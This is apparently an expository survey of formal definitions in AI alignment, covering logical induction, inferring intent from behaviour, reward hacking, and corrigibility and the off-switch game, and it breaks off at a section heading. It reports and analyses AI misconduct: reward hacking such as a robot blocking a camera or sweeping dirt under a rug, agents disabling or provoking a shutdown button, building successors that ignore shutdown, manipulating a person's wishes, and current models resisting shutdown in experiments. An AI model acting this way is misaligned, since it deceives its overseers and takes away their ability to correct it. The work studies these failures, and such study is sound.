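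### A far digit of π

Aaronson wrote in *Stuff That's Happened* that readers of his blog had repeatedly asked how anyone could sensibly assign a probability to a claim about a very distant digit of π. The definition gives an answer, as long as the claim belongs to a sequence.

Let the nth claim be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position already has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. Each claim is easy to state but infeasible to check on the day it appears. Suppose the price of the newest claim keeps falling to 7 cents. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof process to settle the claim, and then buy another the next time the price falls to 7 cents. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, then 1,000 purchases cost $70 and pay about $100. The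 profit keeps growing, and the trader never holds more than one unsettled share. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price keep returning to 7 cents forever. The same argument rules out 9.9 cents, and a trader that sells shares rules out prices that keep returning to 10.1 cents, so the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows.

This result assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits where 7 is more or less common than one in ten. This assumption is very plausible, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s. The result also concerns only the long run. It allows any finite number of absurd prices, so it guarantees nothing about the price for a particular digit on a particular day.

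### A solution nobody can use

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, considering more of them each day. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget, then adds all the orders together, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because the orders change continuously with prices. Over all days, the combined orders can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined orders could too, so no trader can exploit it.

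The resulting algorithm can be right about a statement long before anyone has proved it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. By day n, the algorithm learns to give a probability near 1 to "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", even if running the program on that input would take a million years. It also learns to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

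The algorithm is too slow to be useful. It searches for prices by trying one list after another, and *Logical Induction* calls its running time "abysmal". There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good answers. Suppose a program could calculate, for any claim and any margin, how soon the price must come within that margin of $1 if the claim is a theorem. The price of an unprovable claim stays some way below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. Checking the deadlines would therefore reveal which claims are theorems, but Turing's work implies that no program can do this for every claim.

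### What makes a definition good

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of this kind of work in 1950. He called it explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one, and he proposed four standards for judging the result. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact, and fruitful, meaning that it supports many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as these three standards allow. Similarity can give way to fruitfulness. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out, because the remaining animals have far more in common.

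Researchers most hope to repeat the success of Claude Shannon's concept of entropy. In 1948 Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, measured the information in a source of messages by H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possible symbols. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten gives about 0.47. Shannon proved that no method can compress a long record of tosses without loss to fewer than H bits per toss on average, and that good methods can come as close to H as anyone likes. His definition leaves out what a message means, which a telephone company doesn't need to know to transmit it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British institute AISI, takes entropy as its model and suggests that formalising the right intuitive concepts could make intractable problems in AI security approachable.

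Logical induction is exact and, for what it covers, simple. There is also good evidence of its similarity to the informal concept. Its designers built the algorithm to meet two of the seventeen features on their list, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that versions of ten others followed. This is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of calculation, because one team chose how to make most of the ten precise. No definition could have captured the whole list, because the intuitions behind it conflicted, which only became clear through mathematics. One item asks that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general law become certain of it, and no computable method can do this while also approaching logically consistent beliefs.

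Fruitfulness is harder to judge, because it depends on what the definition is for. In 2018 Nate Soares, one of the paper's authors and then the head of MIRI, described the institute's aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Logical induction meets that aim, because people can now discuss a reasoner with limited time without assuming that it knows all of mathematics.

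John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wants definitions that still work when a powerful system optimises for them, which he calls the "true names" of concepts. Suppose engineers want a program's output to reveal nothing about a secret number, and they train it until the correlation between the two is zero. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is its square, the correlation is zero, yet an output of 0 gives the secret away. Mutual information is zero only when the output reveals nothing about the secret, so a system can't bring it to zero while still leaking information. Logical induction has some of this robustness because its definition already requires that no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

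Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, divides the field's work into defining its terms, exploring what the definitions imply, and solving the problem they state. Exploration is necessary because people don't see all the consequences of a definition at once, which is a case of logical uncertainty. For Shimi, the problem is how to make AI systems behave well. Logical induction defines and explores one small part of good behaviour, and its algorithm shows only that the definition can be met.

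### Did it make any AI system safer?

Logical induction has not been shown to make any AI system safer directly, and no developer is known to have built or checked a system with it. The researchers who developed it never claimed it was a complete answer, and the shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) still calls it a "partial solution".

Garrabrant and colleagues defended the work by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and can't run on any computer, but its method of combining many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They hoped engineers would find it easier to make practical systems reliable by relating them to an ideal system known to behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, offered a different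 defence in 2018, in a fable about people who want to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's laws. In the fable, people who can't work out how a cannonball could circle the Earth forever aren't ready to aim a rocket, even though working it out has no practical use.

Both defences are reasonable, but they are hard to test, because useless theory can look the same as useful theory for decades. "Logical Induction" did propose one test, which was to try a cut-down version, with very simple traders and a limited subject, and see whether it learned logical patterns well. No such method has become a standard tool. The theory has led to some further theoretical work. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer used a related idea to define rational choice for agents with limited computing power.

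Critics make the sharper charge that researchers choose problems they can solve over problems that matter, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The paper gives this some support, since it says traders were limited to polynomial time because that class has convenient mathematical properties. More seriously, the definition doesn't guarantee some of the features most relevant to safety. A logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about or make decisions.

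It also doesn't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. A computer program choosing between actions a, b and c will output only one of them, so to compare the three, it has to consider what would happen if its own code produced an output that the code can't produce. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had argued in 2015 that this question is central to designing robust decision-making. The definition therefore stated a philosopher's worry about mathematical belief largely faithfully, but it was a poor substitute for the safety worry that led the institute to study logical uncertainty.

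The streetlight objection doesn't show that the choice was a mistake. A theory of how a limited agent should decide may well need an account of what it should believe, and people often have to start with the part they know how to study. But this defense would be more convincing if the rest of the theory had followed.

### What became of the programme

MIRI itself lost confidence that they would follow in time. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed soon enough. Its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left that year to continue independently. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.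 MIRI's judgement about timing doesn't imply that the mathematics was wrong.

Others continue the work. *Theory*, a section of the Shallow Review's catalogue, lists ten papers under agent foundations, ten on how different minds come to share concepts (Wentworth's subject), six on a mathematical theory of agents that Vanessa Kosoy leads, and four on "tiling agents", the problem of how an aligned system could modify itself without becoming unaligned. Demski, formerly of MIRI, works on this last problem. The self-trust of logical inductors is relevant to it because a system that rewrites itself has to decide whether to trust its successor's reasoning. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short statement from a small research group, describes many of the group's problems as a matter of deconfusion or finding definitions. AISI is looking for a proof of the computational no-coincidence conjecture,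 a later attempt to state an intuition about mathematics exactly.

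## Intent: how to tell what a person wanted

MIRI wanted a system to understand, when it sees a chess player make a losing move, that she hadn't meant to lose. It is hard to say how the system could know this, since people sometimes lose on purpose, for instance to a child. Users make a similar demand of ordinary assistants when they complain that a system did what they said and not what they meant.

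Some researchers have tried to make the demand precise by asking how a system could work out a person's goal from her behaviour. Others have asked when it is safe to give the system a measurable stand-in for the goal.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by working from behavior to reward. An observer who knows an expert's options and their consequences watches her act and looks for a reward function that explains her choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three methods for doing this.

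Let J(π, R) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under the reward function R, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. If the expert's policy is π_E, a solution is any R for which

J(π_E, R) ≥ J(π, R) for every policy π.

This is a well-defined problem. Anyone who proposes an R can calculate the best policy for it and check whether the expert does equally well. But R = 0 always passes, because if nothing earns any reward, all policies are equally good and the expert's is optimal whatever she does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such answers "just silly", but there are also many sensible ones. For example, a woman who cycles to work may want exercise, cheap travel or a way to avoid crowded trains.

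Ng and Russell knew this and described the full set of reward functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. They suggested choosing one that makes the expert's behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. A computer can find such a function efficiently, and the rule excludes the function that is zero everywhere. But there is no reason to think the chosen function is the person's own, because people often do things they only slightly prefer.

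More varied evidence can narrow the set of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the expert chooses partly at random but favours better actions, following a known formula. An observer can then infer how much worse she considers her second choice from how often she picks it. The paper proves that an observer who sees her pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments can recover her reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

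Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In 2022 Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and three colleagues worked out which reward functions several kinds of data cannot distinguish, and when the difference matters. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one gives a person 5 points each time she enters the kitchen and takes away 5 each time she leaves. If every day starts and ends outside the kitchen, the two functions assign the same total to any given day. Her choices can't reveal which one is hers, but a robot that plans her day can use either. Other differences are harmless in the environment where the observer collected the data but lead to different choices in a new one.

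All these results assume that the observer already knows how the person turns her wishes into actions. In the chess example, the observer can't infer what the player wanted from her losing move without first assuming how well she plays.

### The cake problem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", the process that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

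Suppose a woman eats cake whenever someone offers it. At least three descriptions of her predict this action every time. In the first, eating cake has a reward of 1, refusing has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the option with the higher reward. In the second, eating cake has a reward of −1, refusing still has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the option with the lower reward. In the third, both options have a reward of 0, and she eats cake out of habit because her planner ignores rewards.

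Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and the three descriptions still fit. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour. A perverse planner could make her say "I love cake" because she hates it.

The general theorem has a very short proof. For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so behaviour alone is compatible with every R. In practice, this ambiguity can lead to high *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Building on an earlier result, the paper shows that whatever a robot does for this woman, she might have a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

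### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists always have more than one hypothesis that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. It would be natural to do the same here, since a planner that gets everything exactly backwards sounds contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation (p, R) contains enough information to produce the person's policy, because a program can run p on R. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation. A few extra lines can turn a program for the policy into the explanation "she wants nothing and follows this policy", or into "she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly". Both of these explanations are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest one possible.

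The perverse explanation is also simple. Given any sensible pair (p, R) of planner and reward function, one can put a minus sign in front of R and have p reverse the sign before it starts, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, though the argument for this is not a proof. It has to specify where the person's actions fall short of her wishes, and by how much. In one experiment the paper cites, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wishes would have to include many such details, while the explanation "she wants whatever she does" includes none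 because it treats nothing as a mistake.

There is a loophole, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation is sensible.

People do infer each other's wishes, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, such as what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer what a person wants. Examining how a person reaches a decision might also help. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. She estimates the strength of her cards if she wants the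 money, but judges Bob's confidence if she wants to flatter him. An observer who could read this process and knew what each part meant could tell which motive she had.

Learning from people can still be useful despite the theorem, since developers always make some assumption about human error. When they train a reward model on comparisons between answers, they usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the values of the two answers to her. If A is better by 1 unit, she picks it about 73 percent of the time. This assumption works well for random slips, which cancel out over many comparisons. But if people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, as if it were what they wanted, and more comparisons of the same kind only reinforce the error.

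### Assistance games

In 2016 a group at Berkeley that included Russell proposed having the person help the robot infer what she wants. In what researchers now call an *assistance game*, a person and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these as it watches her. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what she wants and she has a reason to teach it. The best-known small example, the off-switch game, is about whether such a robot would let her turn it off.

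The person's best behaviour can then differ from what she would do alone. Suppose a baker values a loaf at 49 cents and a roll at 51 cents. She can bake two loaves, two rolls or one of each while the robot watches, and the robot will then bake 90 loaves, 90 rolls or 50 of each. Alone, she would bake two rolls, worth $1.02. If the robot concludes that she wants rolls, it will bake 90 of them, worth $45.90. Fifty of each would be worth $50, so she does better to bake one of each, which shows the robot that she values the two almost equally.

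This works only if she and the robot have the same understanding of what her baking means. A baker who isn't thinking about the robot will make two rolls. A robot that expects her to be teaching will take this as a sign that she strongly prefers rolls, and will choose wrongly. To avoid this, the robot's model of the human has to specify how she chooses, what she knows about the robot and what mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these facts about the planner can't be learned from behaviour alone. An assistance game can still be a good design, because a robot that is unsure of the goal has a reason to ask, but it can infer what she wanted only as well as its designers modelled how she behaves.

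In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) adds that the game assumes a person's values take the form of a single function that gives every outcome a number. He considers this a moral claim disguised as a modelling choice.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Developers often skip the inference and write a reward function that roughly matches what they want. They call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score in a way they didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the known cases into flaws in the score and flaws in the training environment, such as a bug that lets the system bypass the task, but says the boundary is fuzzy. For programming tasks, a policy document that testers wrote for *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution. These descriptions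 are useful to someone who already knows what the designers intended or which solutions are correct.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the average total that a policy earns under the proxy, and J₂ what it earns under the true reward function. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

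J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while it lowers the true reward.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants it to clear ten pieces of dirt from her flat, so the true reward is the number of pieces it removes. She can't inspect the flat herself, so she scores the robot by how many pieces disappear from a camera's view. If the robot cleans properly for an hour, it removes seven pieces and scores 7 on both measures. If it sweeps all ten pieces under a rug, it scores 10 on the camera measure but earns a true reward of 0, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2017, when a robot in training learned to put itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

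Some imperfect proxies are safe by this definition. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that decides which rooms to clean out of three, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises its score can lower the true total. If she rewards it only for the attic, it can raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which lowers the true total from 2 to 1. In this example, a proxy can leave out rooms as long as their combined value is no more than the value of any single room it includes.

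These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Suppose the owner with the camera removes the rug, and each day the robot can stay in its dock, clean only the hall or clean the whole flat. These choices remove 0, 4 and 10 pieces. The camera has a better view of the hall, so it scores them 0, 5 and 10. Both measures rank the choices in the same order. But a robot that cleans the whole flat on 45 percent of days and otherwise stays in its dock averages 4.5 on both. If it switches to cleaning the hall every day, the camera's average rises to 5 and the true average falls to 4. Only a hall score of exactly 4 rules out every such switch, and that score makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

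The paper's main theorem is that if the set of policies includes all randomised ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. A trivial proxy is safe but useless, because it gives the robot no reason to do anything. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But if the policies are limited to a finite list, there is always some proxy that is useful and unhackable, though imperfect.

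### What follows from such a strict definition

On its face, the theorem means no realistic proxy is safe. If a robot's owners reward it for one narrow task but also care about other things, its reward function is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people should treat a learned reward function as an aid to training, check the resulting policy before using it, and limit either the available policies or how hard the system optimises.

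But the definition is so strict that it hardly separates dangerous proxies from harmless ones. A proxy that is wrong by a millionth is hackable, and so is one that rewards sweeping dirt under rugs. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward. As the paper points out, a dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, yet no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. An unhackable proxy would guarantee that hacking won't happen, but almost no proxy can be unhackable, and learning that a proxy is hackable tells an engineer very little about whether hacking will occur.

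Later researchers have used the definition more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for a corrected proxy, and proves under its assumptions that the corrected proxy is unhackable on those two. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the policy that somebody might actually use.

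*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the definition with one based on ordinary behaviour. People choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, high average speed usually means short journeys. The new definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

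This definition also leads to a remedy. Let χ² measure how far a policy's visits to each combination of situation and action depart from those of the base policy. It is zero if they are the same and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

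If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. Developers can therefore train a system to raise the proxy while penalising it for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the true score is the negative of total commuting time. The base policy scored −2,280, the policy trained on the proxy alone scored −57,380, and the best policy trained with this penalty scored −1,150.

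The new definition is much closer to what engineers mean by reward hacking, but it leaves out some cases. Suppose the owner's old robot removed three pieces of dirt, and a new one removes four and sweeps six under the rug. The new robot scores higher on the true reward, so the definition doesn't count this as hacking. The guarantee also doesn't cover useful behaviour that is entirely new, because χ² is then infinite.

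More importantly, nobody can calculate r without the true reward. The researchers could calculate it in their simulations because they had written down a true reward for each one. They had none for language models, so they used a larger reward model as the "true" one and a smaller model as the proxy. They didn't train a system directly on the larger model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a system could hack that too.

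### Alignment as generalisation

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes describing an intention by a large collection of specific requirements, which avoids the need for a single true reward function. Its main example is driving. A car that imitates human drivers may improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people position themselves on a wide road, while becoming more likely to hit a rare obstacle. With separate requirements, doing better on wide roads can't make up for failing on obstacles.

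Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly the system does in a situation, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a larger population T. The aim is to find a system h that makes this probability small:

P( average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ), with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

Developers train the system on some of the requirements. The alignment problem is then whether the system also meets requirements from the same population that it wasn't trained on. This is the standard question of learning theory, with requirements in place of examples.

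Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to tell whether a finished system meets its requirements. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want to know whether the system misses more than 1 percent of requirements by more than 0.1. They can draw 600 new requirements at random, test each in 35 new situations, and accept the system only if it passes every one. A system that misses more than 1 percent by that much has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The result holds regardless of how the system works. If the developers use the failures to improve the system, they must test it again on new requirements.

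The paper also gives a training method that keeps shifting weight to the requirements the system meets least well. If some possible system meets every requirement by a margin, and ordinary training reliably finds a good system for each weighting, the method produces a collection of models that meets every training requirement on average over a random choice of model. An individual model may still fail some of them. How many requirements a system must train on before it will meet new ones remains an open problem.

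This is a clear advance in stating the problem, because the terms are fixed and developers could collect the data for the test. But every guarantee is relative to T, which someone has to choose. If no requirement in the population concerns dirt under rugs, a robot that hides dirt there can pass all 600 tests. The permitted 1 percent could also include the requirement that matters most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture the intention is still an unsolved problem. They suggest that an AI system might help by proposing requirements, but warn that it could overlook the same things as the system under test.

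### Intentions that are unformed, conflicting or changed by the system

Nearly all of these definitions assume that the person had a settled goal before the system began to serve it, but often she didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed what people said they valued, and others in which people reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Someone planning a holiday may have no preference between the mountains and the sea until an assistant shows her some photographs. In that case the assistant has no earlier wish to discover, and Großmann's rule of fixing the intention in advance can't be applied.

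A person's values can also conflict in a way that no reward function can represent. Suppose a student can't rank a career in medicine against one in music. An extra $100 a year would make the medical career slightly better, but she still couldn't rank it against music. A reward function would have to assign each career a number. If neither number were higher, the two careers would be equal, and the extra $100 would put medicine ahead. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that values such as liberty and equality often have no correct ranking, so the problem isn't always that a person doesn't know her own ranking.

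The conflict of values is one of three parts of what Spizzirri calls the specification trap. Another is David Hume's observation that facts about what people do never imply what ought to happen, which Armstrong and Mindermann also saw as underlying their theorem. The third is that people write a system's values for one world, and the system changes that world once it is widely used. For example, an assistant might have a rule to get consent before it acts. After years of friendly conversation, its users may approve things they would once have refused, and the rule leaves unclear whether that still counts as consent.

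Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices doesn't help if the data record conflicting values, and keeping several objectives side by side doesn't help if their meanings change. He concludes that a specification runs into these problems when it stops changing in response to the people and events it governs. He doesn't claim to prove that no fixed specification could work, and he accepts fixed ones for limited tools that people monitor from outside. The argument about conflict proves less than he suggests, since people with conflicting values also have to act, and nobody concludes that they can't act well. His point about change is stronger, because none of the formal definitions above allows the goal to change.

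Letting the goal change creates a different danger, which Armstrong and Mindermann work out in an appendix. Suppose a robot can satisfy a woman's present wishes to a level of 50 out of 100. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. It could then satisfy her new wishes to a level of 100, and her original wishes would still reach 49.6. The robot is 99 percent sure that her original wishes are the ones that count. If it manipulates her, its expected score is 0.99 × 49.6 + 0.01 × 100, or about 50.1, which is slightly more than the 50 it would get otherwise.

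They tried to define such interference as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on her own reward function. By that definition, a robot overrides her wishes if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational, but not if it takes control of her decisions to make her rational. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A specification that stays open to revision therefore depends on people being able to correct the system even after it has influenced what they want.

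## Correction: how to guarantee that a system can be shut down or changed

Ordinary software is easy to correct. People who find a fault stop the program, change it and start it again. Correction could become hard if a system could foresee it and act to avoid it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could build a powerful system with no incentive to resist correction, and set four informal requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should tend to repair it, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops, so any system it builds must be corrigible too.

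### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

Suppose a robot maximises the number of boxes it packs. Its owners notice that it crushes the contents, and they want to change its goal to packing carefully. The robot may understand this, but it compares futures by how many boxes it packs, and it will pack fewer if its owners change the goal and none if they switch it off. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even without an instinct for survival. Soares and colleagues argue that this holds for almost any goal, because a goal is usually better achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it.

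*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a mathematical version of this argument. Many models represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, while continuing keeps other outcomes open. Suppose an agent can either stop or go on to any of nine other final states. If the rewards for all ten states are random, stopping is best only one time in ten.

Developers don't choose rewards at random, however. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises this objection to a related theorem, which assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad points out that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. It may likewise apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to new cases. The argument from fixed goals explains why a system that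 gives no weight to people's wishes would resist correction, but it can't predict how often training will produce such a system. In experiments, some current models have resisted shutdown, though clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

Soares and colleagues wanted a design that never gives the system an incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button. They rejected the obvious remedy of penalising those actions, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. The system would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that fell outside the written definition of deception.

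### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues made the question exact by modelling shutdown as a button press. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. U_N may contain mistakes. The problem is to combine the two into a function U that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. It should build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should maximise U_N.

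An agent that maximizes U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does can have an incentive to control whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 100 and there is an even chance that the programmers will press. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent expects 50. Disabling the button would lose it 5 but guarantee 95, so it disables the button. If shutdown is worth 200, the agent expects 150, but it could get 200 by making sure the button is pressed. If it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to provoke the programmers into pressing it. Only a shutdown value close to 100 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the agent expects more or less from normal work.

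*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, recalculates the compensation for each action. If a is the agent's first action, its utility is U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) when somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first part of f gives the agent all the utility it would have expected from carrying on. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

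Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button. f(a) is fixed by then, so the agent can increase its total utility only by doing what U_S rewards. They also proved that the agent will not give up any U_N just to change the probability of a press. Both results assume that the agent calculates its expectations and maximises utility exactly, and that the programmers have managed to write U_S.

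The method gives the agent no incentive to create successors that obey shutdown commands. Suppose the agent needs machines for a building site. It can get a utility of 100 from normal work with machines that ignore shutdown commands, or 99 with slightly slower machines that obey them. If the programmers press the button while the disobedient machines are running, U_S gives −1,000,000. But the compensation then rises to 1,000,100, so the agent still expects 100 and chooses the disobedient machines.

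The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to cause a press itself. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so the agent expects 10 from normal work if the button stays unpressed. If the arm presses the button, the compensation gives the agent the same amount. It therefore builds the arm. This breaks the condition against causing a press, but it is consistent with the theorem because the agent gave up nothing to change the odds of a press.

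Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a repair called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" means that the calculation imposes the press, or its absence, from outside. The agent has to prepare for both cases but gets no credit for making either more likely. On the building site, the disobedient machines now score 100 − 1,000,000 and the obedient ones score 99. The arm gains nothing either, because imposing "no press" from outside leaves the coin fair. The agent still has no incentive to give its operators the information they need to decide when to press.

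### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as an assistance game, in which a robot's goal is to help a person but it is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her choose whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's planned action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case holds and never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 between deferring and acting at once is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly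 better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

People do make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted without asking. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, the robot does better to defer only when e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99 percent sure its plan is good will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time.

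That is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a confident robot to override an adult it believed was confused. Designers can't avoid this by keeping the robot permanently unsure, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants does its job worse.

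The game is well posed as a mathematical problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. As a simplification, the game makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

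### When the robot's model is wrong

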